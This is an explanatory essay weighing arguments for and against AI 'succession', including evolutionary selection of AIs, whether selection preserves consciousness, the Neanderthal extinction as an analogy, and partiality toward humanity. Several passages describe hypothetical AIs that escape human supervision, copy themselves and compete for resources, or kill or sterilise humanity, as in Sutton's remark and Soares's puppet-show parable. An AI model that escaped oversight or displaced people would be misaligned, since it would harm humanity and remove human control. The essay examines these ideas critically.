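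Hendrycks names Page, Schmidhuber and Sutton in a section titled "Evolution Is Not for the Good of the Species", where he accuses many such thinkers of conflating evolution with progress and goodness. He argues that unrestrained evolution could harm the AIs too. Competition leads to arms races in claws, shells, toxins and antibodies, which use up resources and often leave a species no better off than its ancestors. Altruism is also hard to sustain. A population of altruists may do better than one of egoists, but a selfish member can exploit the others and leave more copies of itself, so selfishness spreads until everyone is worse off. AIs that evolved this way might live in perpetual conflict, and might suffer in it.

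If this is right, even someone who cared only about the AIs would have a reason to restrain the process. Hendrycks adds that successionists would lose very little, by their own standards, by being cautious. He estimates that slowing down would forfeit at most a few colonised galaxies a year, while rushing could lose everything.

The prediction of perpetual conflict is less well supported than the general point about selection. Elsewhere in the paper, Hendrycks expects AIs to favour one another and cooperate within groups, which is part of why he fears for humans. Groups of AIs could still come into conflict, but he doesn't show that conflict would dominate their lives.

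In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich question whether AI development resembles blind natural selection. Hendrycks relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, some variants leave more descendants than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems may well meet these conditions, but so do dogs, which breeders have often selected for docility. People also kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. The three conditions can therefore produce the opposite of selfishness when someone with foresight does the selecting.

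Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are still domesticated in this sense, because humans decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. Commercial competition needn't change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand safety. Security failures exposed after the Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

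They don't claim that domesticated AIs would be safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AIs. They also accept that AI is more opaque than an aeroplane and can fail in many more ways. And they agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AIs "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

This is a serious objection to Hendrycks's forecast, but it doesn't help the evolutionary argument for succession. If AI development is more like breeding than natural selection, people would be responsible for succession and could not excuse it as the next step in a process nobody controls. Boudry and Friederich do share Sutton's prediction that superintelligent AIs will design their own successors. They see no reason why such capable beings would submit to blind selection.

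### Would selection preserve consciousness?

Verdon, by contrast, sees no need to worry about unconscious "zombie" minds. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he puts them at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" to "conscious/higher-level forms". He pairs "conscious" with "higher-level", but he expects higher forms to win because intelligence helps them find and use resources. That is a reason to expect intelligent successors, who would be conscious only if intelligence comes with consciousness.

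There is some evidence that intelligence and consciousness go together. Humans are the most intelligent animals, and they are conscious. Consciousness has also survived a long period of selection, so it may be useful or come with something useful. But this evidence is about brains, and some cognitive scientists and philosophers think consciousness is rooted in the needs of a living body. If they are right, software could be highly intelligent without being conscious.

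In *The future of human evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues that unguided evolution could go on producing complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating every form of being that people care about. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) describes one of his scenarios, in which people learn to hand over all their thinking to external programs that aren't conscious. If those who did so outcompeted the rest, consciousness could disappear while intelligence kept growing. The same essay compares AIs that have shed their moral constraints to "Spiegelman's monsters". These were strands of viral RNA that lost most of their original sequence when a biologist copied them repeatedly in a test tube, because the shortest strands copied fastest.

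Bostrom argues from scenarios, and nobody has observed an intelligent lineage losing consciousness. Selection would remove consciousness only if it used up resources and wasn't needed. Neither side has direct evidence, but Bostrom only has to show that the loss is possible, while telling people not to worry requires good evidence that it won't happen. He thinks that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits lead to success.

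The "thermodynamic" part of Verdon's claim is weaker still. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* checks the work by Jeremy England on which he relies. England compares the chances that a system driven by outside energy will move from a state A to either of two others, B and C. His result has roughly this form, where Δ means the value for B minus the value for C:

ln [P(A→B) / P(A→C)] = − Δ(distance from equilibrium) + Δ(ease of reversal) + Δ(average dissipation) − Δ(variability of dissipation)

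A positive total means that B is more likely. The e/acc argument uses the third term, which makes a state that dissipates more energy more likely if everything else is equal, but it rarely is. Suppose a tree and its soil are sealed off so that only radiation can get in or out. Nearly all the sunlight eventually turns into heat with or without the tree, so dissipation barely differs, and the patch without a tree is closer to equilibrium. Mercury has no life, yet it receives and dissipates roughly as much solar energy in total as the Earth does. The theory also assumes an outside source of energy, and physicists know of none for the observable universe as a whole. England's derivation seems correct, but it doesn't show that the universe favours intelligence, and none of its terms relates to consciousness.

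### How far to distrust nature

In *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the attitude behind Yudkowsky's essays "deep atheism." A deep atheist doesn't believe in God and also refuses to trust nature, or intelligence on its own, to produce good things. If a good God had made the world, people could trust that whatever exists is good in some way, even when they couldn't see how. Without such a God, they need evidence that each thing is good, whether it is a wasp or an AI successor.

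Carlsmith is sympathetic to much of this, but he thinks Yudkowsky conflates a rule of good reasoning with factual judgments about how far to trust things such as parents, institutions and natural processes. The rule is that nobody should believe something is good just because they want it to be. Someone can follow that rule, look at the evidence and end up more trusting than Yudkowsky.

How much someone should distrust an unplanned future also depends on what they value. Carlsmith imagines shaking a box of sand. The result will almost certainly disappoint someone who thinks only a sandcastle would be good, but it will satisfy someone who thinks anything without suffering would be good. Yudkowsky thinks value requires a very particular arrangement, so he expects most possible futures to be worthless. A successionist with broader tastes could reasonably expect more from an unplanned future.

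Carlsmith also checked one of Yudkowsky's examples of nature's brutality and couldn't confirm it. The biologist Michael Wade had bred flour beetles by selecting groups with small populations. Yudkowsky wrote that the adults adapted by eating eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". Carlsmith found that, in the paper Yudkowsky cites, these beetles ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than the control group, and at about the same rates as beetles from groups selected for large populations. He found nothing about female larvae in particular, though he allows that the result may come from another paper. Critics of successionism should stop using the example unless someone finds such a paper. The wider argument doesn't depend on it, because the wasps and the starving elephants also illustrate nature's brutality.

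### Human values evolved too

If evolution is no moral authority, a successionist may ask why anyone should trust human values, which evolution produced. Yudkowsky considers this question at the end of *Thou Art Godshatter* and replies "So what?", though he agrees that the tastes by which he judges evolution came from evolution.

His reply is better than it sounds, because a value's origin neither justifies nor discredits it. Parental love evolved because it helped parents pass on their genes, but parents who learn this have no reason to love their children less. Hostility to strangers probably evolved too, but that doesn't excuse it. People keep the love and resist the hostility because of their other values. Huxley similarly argued that even a complete account of how the sense of beauty evolved would neither strengthen nor weaken the intuition that something is beautiful.

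The objection is more troubling for moral realists, who believe that moral truths exist regardless of what anyone values. If those truths lie outside nature and have no influence on it, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given people accurate moral intuitions. Carlsmith argues that, on that view, humans are no better placed to know what is good than an AI that wants only to make paperclips. He and Yudkowsky avoid the problem because neither thinks human values have to match anything outside nature.

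Successionists who are moral realists face the same difficulty, because their admiration for intelligence and complexity evolved, just as other people's attachment to their children and species did. If an evolved origin discredited the attachment, it would discredit the admiration too.

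## Was the Neanderthals' extinction justified by what came after?

Sutton has asked people to consider whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone. He pointed out that humans had "many predecessors" and succeeded them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote the remark in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, one of the online answers accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Sutton's point requires only that earlier successions turned out well, not that evolution has goals. The Neanderthals are the usual example of such a succession.

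### What happened to the Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago and disappeared around 40,000 years ago. Homo sapiens reached Europe more than 45,000 years ago, so the two overlapped there for at least 5,000 years, according to Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*. The geneticist David Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, dates the split between their lineages to between 825,000 and 694,000 years ago. Homo sapiens then evolved in Africa while Neanderthals were living in Eurasia, so modern humans did not evolve from Neanderthals.

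Some Neanderthals were nevertheless ancestors of people alive today. Sümer and colleagues date the interbreeding to between 45,000 and 49,000 years ago, and present-day non-Africans get 2–3% of their ancestry from Neanderthals. Genes had also flowed the other way much earlier. To explain this, Reich suggests that relatives of modern humans spread into Europe with a new way of making stone tools and had children with the people already there. The Neanderthals were their descendants, with about 95% of their ancestry coming from the local population. On this account, the Neanderthals themselves came out of a takeover, but one in which nearly all of the earlier population's genes survived. Reich's simulations show only that this could have happened.

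Researchers still disagree about why the Neanderthals died out. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, sort the proposed causes into four groups, which can overlap. Neanderthal populations may have been too small to last, a changing climate or new diseases may have killed them, *Homo sapiens* may have outcompeted them, or *Homo sapiens* may have absorbed them by interbreeding. Their model supports absorption. If small numbers of *Homo sapiens* kept joining Neanderthal groups, they could have replaced almost all Neanderthal genes within 10,000 to 30,000 years, even if they had no advantage over the Neanderthals.

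That model is hard to reconcile with the DNA of the last Neanderthals. In *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) note that geneticists have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago, and none of them had a recent Homo sapiens ancestor. By contrast, all 13 Homo sapiens from Eurasia with sequenced genomes older than 40,000 years had Neanderthal ancestry. One possible reason is that the children of mixed couples mostly grew up among Homo sapiens.

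The evidence on inbreeding is mixed. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen et al., 2026) found that most late Neanderthals in Europe descended from a single maternal lineage that began to diversify about 65,000 years ago, which left them genetically very similar. *What Killed the Neanderthals?* (Kuta, 2026) reported the suggestion that this lack of diversity contributed to their extinction. But Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found that harmful mutations had not built up over time, and saw no sign of recent inbreeding in their best-preserved genome from Belgium. In *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026), one of the researchers, Benjamin Peter, said the population there "does not seem to be dying out".

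Climate alone also looks like a poor explanation for the extinction. Anthropology.net's *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) describes a model of Ice Age Europe in which climate rarely drove the Neanderthals extinct unless the incoming Homo sapiens population grew large. The newcomers therefore probably contributed, but nobody knows whether they killed Neanderthals, took their food or did something less direct. The historian Peter Sahlins (2026), in *News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties*, warns that theories of the extinction often reflect the fears of the society that produces them. People who worry about AI may be especially quick to see the Neanderthals as victims of a cleverer rival.

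### How far the comparison with AI goes

The comparison with AI succession has some merit. A population of intelligent beings lost its place, and eventually its existence, to newcomers, and probably nobody on either side planned it.

But Neanderthals and Homo sapiens inherited similar brains and bodies from the same ancestors, so nobody seriously doubts that Homo sapiens could feel pain or love their children. AIs don't share that ancestry. Learning from human writing is a kind of inheritance, but a system might learn to write about grief without being able to feel it.

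The Neanderthals also left descendants, and AIs can't have children with people. The nearest equivalent would be a merger of humans and machines, which the blogger Scott Alexander considers unlikely in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He points out that surgeons could already implant guns in people's arms, but it would be a terrible idea. Merging with an AI would mean rewiring so much of a person's brain that it might no longer count as theirs. The merged beings would also soon fall behind AIs. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing.

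Finally, no Neanderthal designed Homo sapiens or chose when they would arrive. AI developers decide both what to build and when, so they bear a responsibility that no Neanderthal had. Successionists can also reply to the other differences by pointing out that people could try to design AIs that are conscious, kind and fond of their makers.

### The argument from hindsight

Even an imperfect comparison might show that replacement can be a good thing. The argument goes like this:

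1. It is good that modern humans exist.
2. They exist only because earlier populations gave way to them.
3. So at least one replacement was good on the whole.
4. Therefore, the fact that AIs would replace humans doesn't prove that AI succession would be bad.

Suppose the Neanderthals could have kept Homo sapiens out of Eurasia forever. Few people today wish they had, and the rest seem to admit that replacement can turn out well. This argument has a modest conclusion and starts from a value claim that most people accept, so it doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is".

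The second premise is false if it means that our species exists only because the Neanderthals disappeared, since Homo sapiens had already lived in Africa for roughly 250,000 years by then. It is true of the particular people alive today, because a big enough change 40,000 years ago would have altered who met whom from then on, and none of them would have been born. But everyone alive today probably owes their existence to the Black Death in the same way, and that doesn't make the Black Death good.

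Verdon's claim about species that might have feared "evolutionary forks" avoids this difficulty because it concerns species that were human ancestors. But those species were mostly succeeded by their own descendants. A population that changes slowly over thousands of generations, as parents have children slightly different from themselves, has not been displaced by another population.

Another problem is that everyone now judging the Neanderthals' extinction belongs to the species that survived. If the Neanderthals had outlasted Homo sapiens, their descendants might be just as glad of that outcome. A successionist could answer that Homo sapiens went on to produce vaccines and symphonies, which are good no matter who is judging. But Homo sapiens had produced neither 40,000 years ago, and nobody knows what the Neanderthals would have done with the same amount of time.

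Being glad of an outcome doesn't justify the act that caused it. A man whose parents met only because someone murdered his mother's first husband can be glad to be alive and still want the murderer in prison. In the same way, people can be glad they exist without approving of anything their ancestors may have done to the Neanderthals.

Even if it was good that modern humans succeeded the Neanderthals, that is weak evidence about the next succession. Sutton's "many predecessors" are a biased record of success, because a succession that left no conscious beings would have left nobody to look back on it with regret.

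### What an extinction takes away

The cause of the Neanderthals' extinction is disputed, and it matters morally. If Homo sapiens killed them or drove them from their hunting grounds, many individuals lost years of life. If the Neanderthals had slightly too few children to replace themselves, perhaps nobody died any sooner as a result.

In either case, the world lost a kind of mind and its cultures, and nobody can now ask a Neanderthal what their practices meant. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues describe two genetically similar groups, found at the Belgian sites of Spy and Goyet, whose dead had very different fates. At Spy, the arrangement of the bones suggests deliberate burial, though some researchers question this. At Goyet, marks on the broken bones suggest that somebody ate the dead.

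The value of what followed is a separate matter, and the Neanderthals who died received none of it. Someone who thinks the right action is whatever produces the most total well-being may say that a good enough future outweighs their deaths. Someone who thinks individuals have a right not to be killed will reject that calculation, however good the future is.

AI succession could involve these losses in different combinations. AIs might let everyone live out a comfortable life but prevent them from having children, which would end humanity without cutting any life short. Sutton overlooks this difference when he imagines AIs killing everyone and then asks whether it is so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life. A person can accept that humans needn't be the final form and still object to the killing.

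### Would a superintelligence leave anything of value?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't object to successors just because they aren't human. They care about the welfare of any mind, including one that runs on transistors and has values nothing like their own. They think humanity should build superintelligence one day, and that it would be dystopian to lock the future into the values of 21st-century humans.

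They do object to killing everyone who stands in the way of a grand future, which they compare to supervillainy. They also expect that a superintelligence built in today's rush would create a future with very little value, even by a "cosmopolitan" standard that counts strange alien civilisations as valuable. In their view, it might not be conscious, and if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds. They argue that most possible minds are not cosmopolitan, and that such a mind, if it wanted resources, would take them from everyone else, including any aliens it met. Handing all power to it would therefore defeat the aim of people who want a diverse future.

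Soares illustrates this with a parable. An engineer who values complexity takes comfort in the thought that an AI's values will be complex. The AI then kills everyone on Earth and in the young civilisations around other stars, and fills galaxies with puppet shows that satisfy drives it picked up in training. The puppets never repeat an utterance, so the shows are complex in the technical sense, but the AI has no feelings and nobody is left to watch them.

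Yudkowsky and Soares thus share many of the successionists' hopes and disagree with them mainly about what would happen. The economist Robin Hanson thinks their argument would also support conclusions that are hard to accept. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his 2025 response to their book, he summarises the argument as having two premises. The first is that a mind's training is a poor guide to what it will want once its circumstances change, and the second is that few states of mind have any value. On this argument, future AIs will probably embody little value, and will kill people to get what they want.

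Hanson replies that human descendants will change too, through natural selection and culture. He divides them into a small group called "us" and a much larger one called "them". The same reasoning then implies that "they" will kill "us", because nobody can predict what "they" will want, and that people today should prevent any large population of changed descendants from existing. Hanson considers two possible differences between AIs and these descendants. One is that AIs will change faster, but he thinks human culture also changes fairly fast, and he doubts that speed in calendar time is what matters. The other is that AIs' desires are easier to reshape, but he answers that culture makes human desires easy to reshape too.

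The best answer appears in a comment under his post. Most ways of banging pieces of iron together don't make a working engine, and random changes to a car's blueprint would ruin its engine. But engineers can change the design without ruining the engine, because they choose changes that keep it running. Similarly, the commenter expects valuable things to survive because beings who love fun can deliberately make other beings who love fun.

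This answers the charge that Yudkowsky and Soares must condemn all change, but Hanson still has two good points. The comparison assumes that joy is as hard to produce by accident as a working engine, while Hanson suspects that joy is common. He also suggests that people might have a long time to watch how AIs behave and reward the behaviour they like, which would be more like engineering than random change. And if nobody steers human culture, the commenter's argument also gives people some reason to worry about their distant descendants.

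The history of Neanderthals and Homo sapiens is limited evidence that unplanned change doesn't always destroy value. Nobody steered the two lineages during the hundreds of thousands of years after they split, yet Homo sapiens kept the capacity for joy, and Neanderthals probably did too. But both lineages started from a brain that already had this capacity, so we can't infer from them whether an AI that starts from something quite different would acquire it.

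### Preferring one's own kind

Yudkowsky and Soares defend humanity without asking anyone to favour humans. But *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most people who want to delay AI rely on an unstated preference for the human species rather than on impartial concern for well-being.

Nina Panickssery states such a preference openly in *why i am not a successionist*. She prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits, and she wouldn't let anyone kill or sterilise her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. Philosophers call this partiality, which means giving extra weight to one's family, community or species because it is one's own. She doesn't argue that only biological humans can have value, a claim she thinks would be hard to justify.

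Panickssery would allow humans to develop into something else very gradually, as long as each generation came from the last and endorsed the next. She might even agree to edit herself, gene by gene, into her own distant descendant if she could reflect on each step. But she objects to outsiders taking over. She imagines chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and inherit the planet. She also says she values her children regardless of whether they can produce grandchildren. By the same standard, a Neanderthal's life mattered whether or not it led to anyone now living.

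When successionists say that a more valuable species could take humanity's place, Samuel asks, in her defence of humanity in Vox, to whom it would be more valuable. She thinks that things are valuable only to someone, never from a cosmic vantage point, and that "we're valuable to us". This challenges Sutton's appeal to the point of view of the universe, but it doesn't show that humans matter more than AIs, because AIs would be valuable to themselves too if they were conscious.

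Panickssery calls her preference "hardwired in me from biology". She would be making the successionists' own mistake if she meant that the preference is right because it evolved. One reader replied that he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, but works hard to set it aside. He distinguished having an innate drive from endorsing it. A second reader thought this a bad analogy, since people can keep some inherited preferences without sacrificing their other goals. The first disagreed, because he also wants joy and diversity in every form and thought a world full of humans might leave no room for conscious AIs.

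Panickssery's argument holds if "hardwired" only explains where the preference came from. She has thought about the preference and endorses it, as her critic asked. She says it would be odd to tell other people to prefer her family to their own, but she expects them to share her wish to be allowed such preferences and to see the human species continue. Her position is consistent, but it gives someone who lacks the preference no reason to adopt it. One such person was the AI researcher at the Worthy Successor symposium who was content for humans not to survive.

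Partiality also needs limits, because racists prefer their own kind too. Most people think parents may spend their money on their own child's medicine but may not steal medicine from a sick child next door. A similar limit would allow humans to refuse to hand the future to AIs, but not to treat conscious AIs however they liked.

If humans may favour humans, conscious AIs may presumably favour AIs, so partiality can't settle a conflict between them. By the same logic, Neanderthals who tried to keep Homo sapiens out of their territory would have done nothing wrong, even though people today may be glad that they failed. But no such AIs exist yet. Refusing to create them takes nothing away from them, whereas replacing living people may take away everything those people have. Partiality is therefore a better reason for not building a successor than for mistreating one that already exists.

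### Alexander's conditions

Alexander isn't sure that the future should be human, but to accept successors he would want them to be conscious and to care about art, science and philosophy. He would also be more willing to accept many distinct individuals than a single hive mind. Any AI will study physics if that helps it reach its goals, but music may be a by-product of how human brains work, and an AI built solely for one purpose might have no use for it.

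Even if AIs met all these conditions, it would still bother Alexander if they replaced humans by force. He imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans, and they are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. Alexander bets that even Page would want humanity to fight back. He doesn't think this would make Page a "specieist", any more than it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. He also argues that the aliens' plan would show they were less superior than they thought. He concludes that the basic rights to life, liberty and property come first, and that he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't use force.

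Unlike partiality, this condition protects both sides equally. A Neanderthal could have appealed to it against Homo sapiens, and a conscious AI could appeal to it against people who wanted to destroy the AI.

It doesn't rule out a peaceful end to humanity, though. In the more hopeful of two futures that Alexander describes, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy and remember humans fondly, while the humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they find sexbots more fun than real relationships. He could regard a future like this as "basically fine". Panickssery wants humanity to have descendants, so she would have reason to prevent that ending even if the AIs were conscious, curious and peaceful.
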